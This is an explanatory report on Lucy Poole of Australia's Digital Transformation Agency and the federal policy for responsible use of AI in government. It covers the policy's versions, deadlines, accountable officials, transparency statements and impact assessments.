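# Lucy Poole and Australia's policy for responsible use of AI in government

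## Lucy Poole, her agency and the AI policy

Lucy Poole is Deputy Chief Executive Officer of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), the federal agency that advises on and sets digital policy for the whole Australian Government. The DTA wrote and runs the Policy for the responsible use of AI in government (the AI policy). Since 1 September 2024, federal departments have had to follow it when they use artificial intelligence in their own work. A stricter version 2.0 took effect on 15 December 2025, and most of its new duties fall due on 15 December 2026.

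The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) produced the policy, which covers the Australian Public Service (APS), the federal civil service, and places no duties on private companies. Poole heads the division that handles digital policy, and the DTA has quoted her in its announcements about the AI policy since the launch in August 2024.

### Poole's career

Before joining the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), Poole held senior executive roles at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet and at the Australian Public Service Commission, where she led several transformation programs. Her official DTA profile, *Lucy Poole*, also lists experience in federal and state government, the private sector and the UK civil service. It gives no dates for these posts.

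An undated conference biography, ICEGOV's *Lucy Poole*, lists her as Head of myGov and government digital experience at the DTA. (myGov is the online account people use to reach federal services.) That was probably her earlier job there, because by August 2024 the agency was calling her General Manager for Strategy, Planning and Performance. She signed an article as Deputy Chief Executive Officer in November 2025, and a DTA release the following month used both titles. The division's name stayed the same, so her rank seems to have changed more than her work. She still held the post in June 2026.

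Her division leads digital policy across government and oversees the pipeline of proposed digital investments. A government directory link preserved by ANU Cybernetics indicates that the DTA's AI branch is also under her.

### What the DTA can and cannot require

The DTA is a small agency in the Finance portfolio that describes itself as the government's adviser on digital strategies, policies and standards. The Digital Transformation Agency's *2024-25 Budget Estimates Briefing Pack* (2024), which staff prepared for a Senate hearing on spending, put the agency's funding for the year at $51.7 million and its average staffing at 271. The same budget included a measure for "safe and responsible AI" but gave the DTA no extra money for it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Briefing Pack 2023-24 Additional Estimates Hearing* (2024) records that in July 2023 the DTA lost its digital identity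 function, along with $15 million and 15 positions, to the Department of Finance, and its cyber security functions to Home Affairs.

The DTA's authority over AI comes from the policy, which every non-corporate Commonwealth entity must apply. These entities are the departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth. The DTA can therefore require them to name accountable officials, publish a statement about their AI, share a register of certain AI uses every six months and report high-risk uses.

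The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) cannot approve or veto another agency's AI system under the policy. Each agency judges whether a use falls within scope, assesses its risks and decides whether to deploy it. Agencies also have some freedom in how they set up their internal processes. A small agency with little AI, for example, can amend existing documents or assign someone to guide staff as questions arise. In June 2026 the government added an AI Review Committee, a cross-government panel under the DTA's chief executive, but its advice is non-binding. Poole said the committee is "not designed to replace agency accountability", in remarks published in GovTech Review's *Federal government announces new AI Review Committee* (2026).

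### From taskforce to policy

Central work on government use of AI began in July 2023, when the DTA and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources issued interim advice for public servants on publicly available generative AI tools. On 7 August the two bodies set up the AI in Government Taskforce, which ministers announced in September. It had 18 secondees from 11 agencies, according to the Digital Transformation Agency (2023). Capital Brief's *Albanese government creates taskforce on AI use by public service* named Finance, Health and Aged Care, Home Affairs and the Australian Taxation Office among the contributors.

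The ministers gave the taskforce up to six months. A government subcommittee on the future of work then extended it into mid-2024, with four areas to cover: risk and governance, use cases and adoption, sourcing and infrastructure, and capability and training. In November 2023 the interim guidance gained two "golden rules". Public servants had to be able to explain and take ownership of their advice and decisions, and had to assume anything they typed into a public tool could become public. The taskforce also supported a six-month trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software, which the DTA coordinated from January to June 2024. The taskforce closed on 30 June 2024.

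Agencies had meanwhile taken their own approaches to AI. The reporter Joseph Brookes wrote in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability* that dozens of federal AI projects were under way in 2023 "with little regard to governance frameworks". The Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence in the public sector* records that seven of 40 entities told a parliamentary committee they had blocked or restricted public generative AI tools on their networks.

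When the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) launched the policy, Poole said in its *Responsible choices* that the taskforce had shown that "we need a centralised approach to how government embraces AI" to reduce risks and increase public trust. Some common rules make sense when each agency is improvising. But the announcement did not describe the findings behind this conclusion, and the DTA had co-led the taskforce whose work it was assessing. Poole's remark explains the agency's reasoning, but other evidence would be needed to show that central rules reduce risk.

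### Version 1.1: what the first policy did

The government released the first policy in August 2024. Version 1.1 took effect on 1 September and had three parts under the slogan "enable, engage and evolve":

- **Enable and prepare** dealt with responsibility. Agencies had 90 days from the start date to name accountable officials, the people answerable for carrying out the policy.
- **Engage responsibly** dealt with protecting the public. Agencies had six months to publish a transparency statement on how they use and oversee AI.
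- **Evolve and integrate** called for continuing review of AI uses and for feedback mechanisms, so that practice could change with the technology.

Accountable officials also had to tell the DTA about new high-risk uses. A risk matrix set the threshold, which ranged from moderate consequences that were almost certain to severe consequences that were unlikely but not rare. The DTA strongly recommended AI fundamentals training for all staff, and further training for those who buy, build or deploy AI, but required neither.

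The policy takes its definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This includes much more than chatbots. When Finance Minister Katy Gallagher launched the policy, her examples were a Tax Office system that transcribes calls and detects trends in them, and an app that helps agriculture officials identify pests.

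The policy defines AI broadly but does not bind every government body. Corporate Commonwealth entities, which are legally separate from the Commonwealth, are only encouraged to follow it. The defence portfolio and the national intelligence community are exempt. The exemption covers bodies such as the Australian Signals Directorate and the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation in full, but only the intelligence functions of the Australian Federal Police and the Department of Home Affairs, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Implementation* (2025). Ordinary visa processing at Home Affairs, for example, would not be exempt on this ground. Exempt bodies may adopt parts of the policy where this does not compromise national security.

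Brookes pointed out that the exemption covers dozens of entities, many of them likely to use AI in high-risk ways. Secrecy may justify keeping a statement about intelligence systems off a public website, but it is a weaker reason for exempting an agency from naming a responsible official or assessing a system internally. The exemption leaves a gap because those safeguards then depend on other rules or on the exempt agencies' own choice.

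Version 1.1 was based on the assumption that people who distrust AI will resist its use in government, so low public trust holds back adoption and visible safeguards should help. Poole made the second point in her launch remarks, saying that safe, ethical and responsible use is how government will "meet community expectations and build public trust". The DTA's launch announcement included no measurement of whether distrust slows agencies down or whether officials and published statements reduce it.

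### The APS AI Plan of November 2025

In November 2025 the government moved from guarding against careless use of AI to promoting its use. The Department of Finance, the Australian Public Service Commission and the DTA produced the AI Plan for the Australian Public Service (the APS AI Plan), which Gallagher launched. In an article published the following week, Poole (2025) described the plan's aim as a substantive increase in the use of AI. Gallagher said the government did not see widespread adoption as a way to replace people.

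The plan has three pillars. "Trust" includes the revised AI policy, the AI Review Committee and contract clauses that make suppliers disclose their use of AI. "People" includes mandatory training, standards for consulting staff about workplace changes, and a Chief AI Officer in every agency during 2026 to drive adoption. "Tools" covers shared technology, such as a government-hosted AI platform called GovAI and a chat assistant for public servants, with a test version due in mid-2026.

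A new team in the Department of Finance leads the push for adoption, while the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) remains responsible for the policy and manages the Review Committee. The DTA's *Appendix A*, which sets out the plan's timetable, assigned the Finance team an initial scan of barriers to adoption for early 2026. So more than a year after version 1.1 had treated public distrust as an obstacle to AI, the government still had to investigate systematically what was hindering adoption in its agencies.

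### Version 2.0 and its deadlines

The DTA published version 2.0 of the policy on 1 December 2025, and it replaced version 1.1 two weeks later. Agencies still need accountable officials and transparency statements. The new duties reach further into daily work, and they arrive in stages:

| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| 15 June 2026 | Develop a strategic position on AI adoption |
| 15 December 2026 | Establish responsible operating practices |
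| 15 December 2026 | Put mandatory training on responsible AI in place for all staff |
| 15 December 2026 | Name an owner for each in-scope use case and create an internal register |
| 15 December 2026 | Begin assessing new use cases |
| 30 April 2027 | Check existing use cases and apply the policy to those in scope |

An agency's strategic position sets out where and how it intends to adopt AI. The agency can write a separate strategy or add to an existing one, but it must communicate the position to staff. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Strategy and oversight*, the position should emphasise how the agency can identify and take up opportunities, so the first new duty to fall due was one that promotes adoption.

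The operating practices are more concrete. Agencies need a process for adopting AI uses, a way to inform the staff who design them about Australia's AI Ethics Principles, and clear steps for dealing with incidents. Staff must have a way to report safety concerns, and so must the public, to a degree that suits the agency's use of AI. Training, which version 1.1 only recommended, is now compulsory, though agencies can use a ready-made module from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). ACS (2025), the professional body for Australian technology workers, called this "a significant signal of the skills uplift required". The DTA's *Preparedness and operations* strongly recommends, but does not require, the government's AI technical standard and procurement guidance.

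The register and the assessments apply to individual use cases, each a single application of AI to a particular task. A use case is in scope only if it meets criteria in Appendix C of the policy, and early-stage experiments can fall outside the policy. Before deploying an in-scope use case, an agency must complete an AI impact assessment, which is a structured questionnaire about risk.

The DTA's summary of the timetable is slightly imprecise. In January the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced that the first new requirement "begins on 15 June 2026" and that all the others would take effect in December. Under the policy, however, 15 June was the deadline for having a strategic position, six months after version 2.0 took effect. The summary also left out the later date for existing systems, which appears in the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment*. This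 omission matters for the public because agencies have until the end of April 2027 to bring systems already in use in December 2026 under the new rules, although the DTA urges them to act earlier where practicable.

None of these dates appears to have changed. The APS Academy's *Policy for the responsible use of AI in government*, a training resource for public servants, still presented version 2.0 as the current policy after an update in July 2026. In October, *Australian Digital Health Agency*, an entry on the APS AI Tracker website, which follows agencies' AI statements, still used version 2.0 as its standard.

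### What happens to an agency that does not comply

The policy's main provisions set no penalty for missing a deadline and give the DTA no power to halt a project. An agency that fails to comply mostly risks having the failure noticed. The DTA can see that a register has not arrived, and anyone can look for a transparency statement. Senators can also ask questions. The DTA's packs for the February and May 2024 hearings both listed AI in the APS among the "hot issues" on which its executives needed a briefing.

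Some agencies publish their own progress. By February 2026 the Department of Social Services had added a compliance table to its statement, with most items marked "In development" and due dates running to December, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. The department was not in breach, because those deadlines were still months away. Once they pass, outsiders can use the table to check whether the department met them.

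Funding may give the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) more influence over other agencies. Under a separate framework for overseeing digital investment, officials assess large digital projects from planning onwards, and the DTA noted in its May 2024 briefing pack that projects that fit the government's digital strategy are more likely to win funding. Poole's division oversees this investment pipeline as well as digital policy. However, the DTA tied funding to the broader Data and Digital Government Strategy and did not mention in the pack withholding money from an agency that neglects the AI policy. Privacy law, security rules and the APS Code of Conduct apply to an agency's use of AI whether or not it has met the policy's deadlines.

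## Accountable officials and public transparency statements

The deadlines for naming accountable officials and publishing transparency statements passed long ago, so there is a record to examine.

### Accountable officials

The 90 days for naming officials ended on 30 November 2024. Under version 1.1 of the policy, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountable officials* gave them five duties:

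- answer for carrying out the policy in their agency
- tell the DTA about new high-risk use cases
- act as the agency's contact point for AI coordination across government
- take part in cross-government AI forums, or send a delegate
- keep up with changes to the policy.

An agency can give the role to one person or a committee chair, or split the duties among several people. The standard suggests a chief information, technology or data officer but also allows officials from business or policy areas, who should have enough authority to implement the policy. At the launch, iTnews' *Gov agencies have six months to disclose how they use AI* expected the job to go to technology executives. ANU Policy Brief's *How can government use AI responsibly?* called the open choice between technical and business staff "indecision" and urged agencies to work out what they need from an AI leader.

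According to the Digital Transformation Agency, Poole wanted accountable officials to be "the primary point of partnership and cooperation" within and between agencies. They would connect the right internal areas to their responsibilities, collect information and bring their agency into cross-government work. The first standard also stated that the policy did not make them responsible for their agency's AI use cases, so an agency could comply fully without anyone being answerable under the policy for a particular system.

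The DTA split its accountable official role between two people. Its Chief Technology Officer handled cross-government coordination, and its Chief Operating Officer handled the implementation plan, the monitoring of each requirement and extra staff training. They shared the rest, including governance and a culture that balances risk and innovation. The manager of the DTA's AI branch later replaced the Chief Technology Officer, according to the revision history in ANU Cybernetics' *Digital Transformation Agency*. But the DTA changed only the name and title at the top of the page and still assigned the duties to "the CTO" further down, so readers have to guess that the branch manager inherited them.

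The DTA has also surveyed accountable officials about their agencies' progress with AI. In a speech on 12 August 2025, Poole (2025) reported results from its AI Accountable Officials Survey, which covered 80 agencies. Most were trialling tools, training staff or building AI into their operations, while some had yet to begin. Smaller agencies reported gaps in skills, resources and funding, and worried about data privacy and legal complexity. Poole gave no figures for any of these groups. The survey indicates where agencies want help, but the results she reported are not evidence of whether having an accountable official makes an agency's use of AI safer.

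### Use case owners and Chief AI Officers

Version 2.0 of the policy adds responsibility for individual systems. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability*, each in-scope use case must have an accountable use case owner, whose name goes on a register that the accountable official keeps. The owner must carry out the impact assessment, monitor the use case and recheck the assessment when required.

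An agency can divide ownership of a system between its business and technology areas and change the owner over the system's life. Owners may also delegate the work. This is practical when a system passes from developers to a service team, but the register will only help if it shows who is answerable at each stage.

The accountable officials' duties expanded less. They must now respond to requests for information from the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), and they must report when a use case stops being high-risk as well as when it becomes so. Their report covers the type of AI, its intended application, how the agency reached the rating and any sensitivities. The agency can still go ahead with a high-risk use case. In January 2026 Poole said in remarks published by the DTA that stronger governance of use cases "ensures risks are identified early and managed effectively". Agencies still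 had 11 months to appoint owners, so she was describing what the DTA hoped would happen.

The APS AI Plan calls for Chief AI Officers to speed up AI adoption, while accountable officials are responsible for compliance with the policy. The roles overlap because accountable officials are also meant to balance risk management with innovation. The Standard for accountability sets no rule for how they should work together and does not stop one person from holding both roles.

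Agencies can shape the Chief AI Officer role to suit their size and existing leadership. According to an analysis from socialcyber.co, this would probably produce different reporting lines, responsibilities and resources across the APS, with a risk of competing priorities where an agency adds the role to the job of a chief information, technology or data officer. The DTA suggests the same posts for accountable officials. In a small agency, one executive may have to hold all these roles, but would then have to report high-risk uses of AI while under pressure to roll it out.

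### What a transparency statement must contain

The first transparency statements were due on 28 February 2025. Version 1.1 of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for AI transparency statements* set their minimum content and required agencies to review them at least once a year. Agencies must update a statement sooner if their approach to AI changes significantly or if anything else makes the statement materially inaccurate. They do not have to list individual use cases.

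Agencies have to classify their use of AI by "usage pattern", which is what the AI does, and by "domain", which is the area of work. The original standard had four usage patterns: decision making and administrative action, analytics for insights, workplace productivity, and image processing. It had six domains: service delivery; compliance and fraud detection; law enforcement, intelligence and security; policy and legal; scientific; and corporate and enabling. A system that looks for suspicious patterns in tax returns, for example, would be analytics in the compliance and fraud detection domain. The current classification, in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix D*, adds examples such as weather modelling for scientific work and finance forecasting for corporate work.

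The standard also requires plain language that follows the government's Style Manual. Poole stressed at the launch that statements must "avoid technical jargon".

The DTA has to publish a statement too. The Digital Transformation Agency covered the required items as follows:

| Required item | The DTA's entry |
|---|---|
| Reasons for using AI | The government's commitment to digital innovation; more consistent assessments and more productive staff |
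| Usage patterns | Decision making and administrative action; workplace productivity |
| Domains | Corporate and enabling; service delivery; workplace productivity |
| Public interaction or significant impact without human intervention | None |
| Monitoring | An owner for each IT system and an executive sponsor for each use case, both answerable to the Executive Board |
| Compliance with the law | The responsibility of the same owners and sponsors; no particular law named |
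| Protecting the public | Owners and sponsors look for possible harms and reduce them; staff must train before using Microsoft 365 Copilot |
| Compliance with the AI policy | Two accountable officials and their duties; AI fundamentals training for all staff |
| Last update | 1 December 2025 |
| Public contact | A general email address |

The DTA wrote the standard for transparency statements, and its own statement includes every item the standard requires, but the page has small errors. It lists workplace productivity as a domain as well as a usage pattern, though it is only a usage pattern. The main text says that an AI tool to help evaluate applications to Digital Marketplace Panel 2, a government panel of technology suppliers, will come into use in February 2026, but the update log records it as already in use on 1 December 2025. The DTA also changed one of its accountable officials after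 1 December 2025 without changing the date of the last update.

In its entry on public impact, the DTA reports using no AI that the public may directly interact with, or be significantly affected by, "without a human intermediary or intervention". Its tool for assessing supplier applications makes recommendations to a human, so the entry can be true even if a recommendation keeps a company off the panel. A reader cannot tell whether the DTA considers that effect significant.

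Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and Sinclair, of a national centre for the study of automated decision-making, read 110 transparency statements for *AI Transparency in Practice* (2026). They found that 19 repeated or paraphrased the standard's wording on how AI affects the public. Treasury's version, they noted, could mean that the public never deals with its AI, that the effects are minor, or that the effects are large but a human is involved. They blamed the drafting of the standard, which combined the questions of public interaction, size of effect and human involvement, and recommended that agencies answer each one separately.

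The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) has since partly done this. The current edition of its *Standard for AI transparency statements* requires agencies to say whether the public may directly interact with AI and, separately, whether AI may significantly affect the public. The DTA removed the words about human intervention from both items, so an agency can no longer leave out a system because an official signs off on its output. It did not adopt the third question that Weatherall and colleagues proposed, on whether any AI makes decisions with no human involved. Agencies must now also give the public a way to report AI safety concerns.

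### What the published statements tell the public

The most detailed study of the statements' language is *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (Pan, Gong and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIRO (Australia's national science agency), the Australian National University and the University of Adelaide. They started with a list of 194 government bodies and removed those in defence and intelligence, which left 174. They searched each body's website in November 2025. One body dropped out because of a restructure, and they found statements for 101 of the remaining 173. They then sorted all 2,923 sentences in those statements into ten categories, such as monitoring and impact on the public.

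The transparency statements are short, with a median of 498 words, compared with 4,379 for a set of 50 mobile app privacy policies. They are no easier to read, with a median Flesch-Kincaid grade of 14.16, or about two years of university, compared with 14.07 for the privacy policies. Long official names raise the score because the formula uses only sentence length and syllables per word, but 14 is still a high grade for a page meant for the general public.

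Pan and colleagues also tested the plain-language rule. They had GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, give each statement one point for each of four qualities, and the average was 1.55 out of 4:

| Quality | Transparency statements that passed | Other government documents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple words | 0% | 6% |
| Little jargon, abbreviations explained | 5% | 14% |
| Personal pronouns such as "we" and "you" | 52% | 64% |
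| Inclusive language | 100% | 100% |

The 50 other documents from the same departments' websites averaged 1.84, so the low scores reflect how government writes in general at least as much as how it writes about AI.

The exact average deserves little weight. Every statement passed on inclusive language and none passed on simple words, so only two of the four tests distinguished between the statements. The researchers had instructed GPT-5 to be strict, and their list of bureaucratic words included "assess" and "prepare", which most readers would understand easily. GPT-5 also sometimes penalized abbreviations in the official names of laws or institutions. One researcher checked ten documents by hand, and agreement with GPT-5 was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent, but ten is a small sample. The comparison with other government documents is more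 reliable because the same scorer marked both sets.

All 101 transparency statements covered compliance with rules, and 92% covered monitoring. Only 80% gave the domains in which the agency uses AI, and 74% addressed the impact on the public, though the standard requires both. Some of the 101 bodies published voluntarily, so not every omission is a breach.

Only 40.59% of the statements defined AI. The standard does not require a definition, but the choice of definition determines what an agency discloses. The policy uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI system must infer how to produce its outputs. The Australian Taxation Office excludes "rules-based analytics" on this ground. Pan and colleagues pointed out that an expert may write the rules, or an agency may derive them from data and then fix them in place. Suppose an agency finds from past cases that claims with certain features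 are often wrong, and turns this into a fixed rule for flagging new claims. The rule may carry over any bias in the old cases, yet the agency can leave the rule out of its statement because the system no longer infers anything.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies that the law authorises to use automated decision-making, a term that covers simple computer programs as well as AI. For 74% of them, public information, including their AI transparency statements, did not show whether they used it, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Some of these agencies may not have used it and so had nothing to report. A change to privacy law should help. Weatherall and colleagues noted that, from 10 December 2026, many agencies must describe their automated decision-making in their privacy policies.

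The statements are also weak on human oversight. Services Australia, which handles welfare payments, states that it does not use AI to process claims and that a human makes the final decision. Pan and colleagues found similar assurances throughout the social services sector, but the agencies generally did not explain how the oversight works, such as how staff review outputs or how often they overrule them. Without that information, readers cannot tell whether officials review recommendations carefully or approve nearly all of them in a few seconds. Fourteen of the 110 statements that Weatherall and colleagues read did not address human oversight, and seven of those came from bodies that were using AI.

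The same researchers could not tell from five statements whether the agency used AI. Eleven statements did not mention an accountable official, and eight of those were from agencies using AI. These agencies may have named their official to the DTA privately, but the public would still not know whom to ask. Some agencies disclosed much more. The Australian Research Council gave its official's name, phone number and email address, and IP Australia described a fully automated tool for checking trade marks. Weatherall and colleagues found such specific examples the most useful part of any statement, but the DTA still does not require them.

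When the first statements came out, Poole told Information Age (*Government agencies fail AI transparency test*) that they only had to give an overview and would help build public trust. Critics interviewed for the same article wanted more than an overview. The Taxation Office had 43 AI models in operation or development but described their role in broad terms such as "fraud detection". Home Affairs disclosed that it used AI to predict risks in visa programs but did not make clear whether this included the tools that set the order of character-based cases. People can learn from such an overview that an agency uses AI, but not whether AI affected their own visa or tax return.

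### How many agencies have complied

Not all of the 72 bodies without a statement in the study by Pan and colleagues breached the policy. The researchers described their list as non-corporate Commonwealth entities, which the policy binds. But the official list, the Department of Finance's *Flipchart of PGPA Act Commonwealth entities and companies* (2026), had only 106 of these in July 2026. With 74 corporate entities and 17 companies, it had 197 bodies in total, close to the 194 that the researchers started with. The department's *Table of Changes to the Flipchart* (2026) records only a few additions and removals over the preceding year, so the numbers in November 2025 were much the same.

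At least 68 of the 174 bodies in the study were therefore outside the policy's mandatory scope. Some of them published statements anyway. If 20 did so, the number the DTA later reported, then at least 48 of the 72 bodies without a statement were not required to publish one. The true figure is probably higher.

Only 55 of the bodies bound by the policy met the February 2025 deadline for publishing transparency statements, according to Information Age. Part of the delay was the fault of the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA). The agency has acknowledged that it failed to reach a small number of bodies until 26 March, including two that support the setting of accounting and auditing standards. Those two complied the next day. By November 2025, the DTA considered that all 92 bound bodies had published their statements.

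Weatherall and colleagues had reason to doubt that figure. The DTA's list of 92 included the Australian National Preventive Health Agency, which had stopped operating in 2014 and for which they could find neither a statement nor a website. They also listed 30 bodies that might be bound but for which they could find no statement. That list has the same weakness as the one in the study by Pan and colleagues, because it includes the Reserve Bank and the National Gallery, which are corporate entities. The researchers had struggled to establish who was bound because the DTA had not published a list.

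The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) opened a central register of statements in March 2026, as Weatherall and colleagues had recommended the month before. By then, all 94 bound agencies had published statements, and another 20 had done so voluntarily (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026). Lauren Mills, who was acting in Poole's position, said the statements were "never a set and forget exercise", and the DTA was using its regular briefings for accountable officials to push for better ones. But the register, *Australian Government AI transparency statements* (Digital Transformation Agency, 2026), carries a notice that the DTA does not validate or endorse what agencies write, so the count of 94 does not show that each statement contains what the standard requires.

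An independent count was slightly lower. The Australian National University's tracker, which Ben Swift began during the launch of the APS AI Plan in November 2025, copies the statements every day and records each change. In June 2026, ANU Cybernetics' *How the Australian Government talks about its use of AI* listed 126 agencies, of which 112 had published statements, 11 were exempt and three had yet to publish. The tracker uses a different list of agencies, and ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* describes its sorting of them as a best-effort reading of their obligations, so the three missing statements still need checking and are not proven breaches.

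The tracker had logged 436 changes in seven months, which suggests that agencies revise their statements, although website redesigns and copying errors account for some of the total. It also measures shared wording. The federal health department's statement scored 0% for original text, meaning that all of it matched the DTA's template or other agencies' statements. This score may overstate how much the department copied, because the tracker cannot show who copied whom, and several small health bodies that use the department's computer systems could have copied its text.

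## Assessing and reviewing individual uses of AI

A transparency statement describes an agency's AI in general terms. The policy relies on the AI impact assessment to check particular systems. The DTA piloted a draft of the assessment with volunteer agencies in late 2024, and its report on the pilot is still the main evidence on how the assessments work.

### The national framework and the pilot

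In June 2024, Australia's federal government and its counterparts in the states and territories announced the National framework for the assurance of AI in government. It is a set of shared principles for checking government AI, in line with Australia's AI Ethics Principles. From September to November 2024, the DTA piloted a form that officials could fill in to show that a use case followed those principles.

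The two are easy to confuse because the DTA called its form the "AI assurance framework" at the time. It later renamed the form the "AI impact assessment tool", saying this would clarify the form's scope and purpose (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

The draft had 11 sections, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*. In the first three, an officer described the purpose and expected benefits of the use case and rated its main risks. If every risk was low, an executive could endorse the use case and the assessment ended there. If any risk was medium or high, the assessment continued through sections 4 to 11, which covered matters such as fairness, privacy, testing and legal review.

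The first stage also included the question of whether something other than AI could do the job. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *DTA pilots new AI assurance framework*, Poole said non-AI services "could be more cost-effective, secure, or dependable". The question is still in the current tool. Officers must first describe the problem without mentioning AI, then briefly outline the alternatives. The order is sensible, but an agency that has already decided to use AI could answer in a line or two.

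### What the pilot found

The 21 volunteer agencies reported 43 use cases. Twenty-two ended at the first stage of assessment, 14 went further, and agencies did not specify the type of assessment for the other seven. Only two use cases received a high-risk rating.

According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Context, data and rationale*, agencies did not finish any of the 14 longer assessments. No assessment completed the legal review, and only a handful went through a formal internal governance review. Agency lawyers wanted to know more precisely what they were signing off. They usually need at least several weeks to give advice, and the pilot lasted only three months. Some of the 14 assessments covered low-risk systems that agencies put through the extra sections as an exercise. The pilot therefore provided little practical experience of the part of the form designed for riskier systems.

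Sixteen agencies returned 23 surveys. In about two-thirds of them, respondents said the draft had helped identify risks that existing processes would have missed. (The DTA gives the figure as 65% in one place and 68% in another, probably because the second calculation leaves out one blank answer.) Half said it helped them manage such risks, and 41% said it led to changes in the project. Nearly 90% said they completed the form within five working days.

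The 41% is the most encouraging result because it suggests the form sometimes changed what agencies built. But the surveys recorded the opinions of volunteers, and 13 of the 23 covered only the first stage. The DTA was also evaluating its own tool, and it studied how agencies completed the assessments rather than what they wrote in them. The surveys cannot show whether officials rated the risks correctly or missed serious ones.

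The small number of high-risk ratings, only two, is also hard to interpret. It may be about right, because most agencies tested simple systems at an early stage. But the DTA acknowledged that staff unfamiliar with AI may have rated risky systems as low-risk and ended the assessment too soon.

### Rating risk before safeguards

In the pilot survey, 43% of responses named the risk assessment as a particular challenge. The draft told officers to rate each risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments", so each rating combined a judgement of how serious the risk was with a judgement of how well the safeguards would work. The Digital Transformation Agency concluded that this made subjective or inconsistent ratings more likely.

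Suppose two agencies plan to use the same AI tool to shortlist job applicants, with a manager checking each list. An officer at the first agency trusts the manager to catch any bias and rates the risk low. An officer at the second expects the manager to approve most lists without much thought and rates the risk medium. The first agency can stop after section 3, so it never has to explain how the manager's check will work.

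The December 2025 tool separates inherent risk from residual risk. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officers first rate eight kinds of inherent risk, which is the risk before any new safeguards. The highest rating becomes the overall rating. If any risk is medium or high, the agency must complete a full assessment, narrow the system until its risks are low, or drop it. Officers rate the residual risk, which remains after safeguards, only at the end of the full assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* also tells them to choose the higher rating when they are uncertain or disagree.

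This is a clear improvement, though officers still have room for judgement. They rate inherent risk on the assumption that "existing baseline or standard controls" are in place, so an agency could argue that a manager's check is standard practice and rate the risk as if the check worked.

The DTA also changed the tool's legal section, which now asks whether the agency has sought legal advice and on what subject. This should remove some of the delay, but also makes it easier to proceed without legal advice. The guidance is firmer about automating decisions made under an Act, which generally requires express authority in legislation. Agencies should get legal advice before using AI for this purpose.

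### A worked example: AI that triages compliance cases

In an April speech, Poole (2026) gave the example of an AI model that helps with compliance cases by sorting referrals, suggesting risk ratings or recommending next steps based on past cases. She warned that if the data is scattered across several systems and it is unclear who owns the model, the agency could treat similar cases differently and struggle to trace why. Poole was speaking about integrating AI with existing systems and did not apply the policy to the example, but it can illustrate the steps in version 2.0.

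During the design phase, the agency checks whether the use case is in scope. The Digital Transformation Agency lists five criteria, and meeting any one is enough:

- The use, misuse or failure of the AI could cause more than insignificant harm.
- The AI will materially influence administrative decisions.
- The public may interact with the AI, or feel significant effects from it, without human review.
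- The AI is designed to use personal, sensitive or security classified information.
- The DTA has directed agencies to treat the use case as an elevated risk.

The triage system would almost certainly use personal information and would probably influence administrative decisions, so it would be in scope even if an official approved every recommendation. The policy exempts early experiments only if they do not commit the agency to the use case, do not risk harming anyone and do not add privacy or security risks. A trial on real case files would probably not qualify.

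The agency then adds the system to its internal register and names an accountable owner. This addresses part of Poole's concern, but naming an owner does not determine who can change the risk rules or who audits the results. The tool has a place to record these roles, though under the guidance this creates no new requirement for agencies to have them. Some agencies have set up their registers early. The Department of Education had one by April 2026, eight months before the deadline, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Education*.

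Next comes the risk rating. Suppose officials used to investigate people from certain communities more often than others. A model trained on those cases could learn to rate new cases from the same communities as riskier. The guidance classes discrimination as "major" if it causes significant, tangible harm to individuals and several communities. The rating then depends on how likely that harm is, as in the matrix from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*:

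| Harm | Low risk if the harm is | Medium risk if the harm is | High risk if the harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insignificant | rare, unlikely or possible | likely or almost certain | (never high) |
| Minor | rare or unlikely | possible or more probable | (never high) |
| Moderate | rare | unlikely, possible or likely | almost certain |
| Major | (never low) | rare or unlikely | possible or more probable |
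| Severe | (never low) | rare | unlikely or more probable |

The risk is medium if the officer considers the major harm "rare" or "unlikely", and high if the officer considers it "possible", so the system would need a full assessment in any case. The DTA published this matrix with version 1.1 of the policy. The current tool uses the same five levels of consequence but has its own matrix, and some ratings may differ.

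Rating a harm as "possible" rather than "unlikely" can move a use case from medium to high risk. An agency only has to consider whether a board or senior executive should govern a medium-risk use case. For a high-risk one, this oversight is compulsory, and the agency must also report the system and review it every year. The agency has to choose between the two ratings with little evidence about how often a new system will cause harm.

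Because the triage system is at least medium-risk, the officer moves on to the full assessment. The officer must define fairness, which under the guidance can mean treating similar individuals similarly or producing similar outcomes across groups. These can conflict. If people in one group file late more often, a system that treats all late filers alike will flag a larger share of that group. The officer must also explain why the data is suitable, how the agency will test the system and how people can challenge a decision. To reduce the risk, the agency might correct the old case data, test the results for differences between groups and require staff to record their reasons. The officer then rates the residual risk.

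An approving officer has to endorse the assessment. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) allows the use case owner to fill this role, so the person responsible for the system may approve the judgement that it is safe enough. A stricter rule would require someone else to approve it, at least for high-risk systems. An agency must finish the assessment and put the agreed safeguards in place before it deploys the system. It can use its own process instead of the DTA's form if that process covers everything in the form and gives the same or a higher risk rating.

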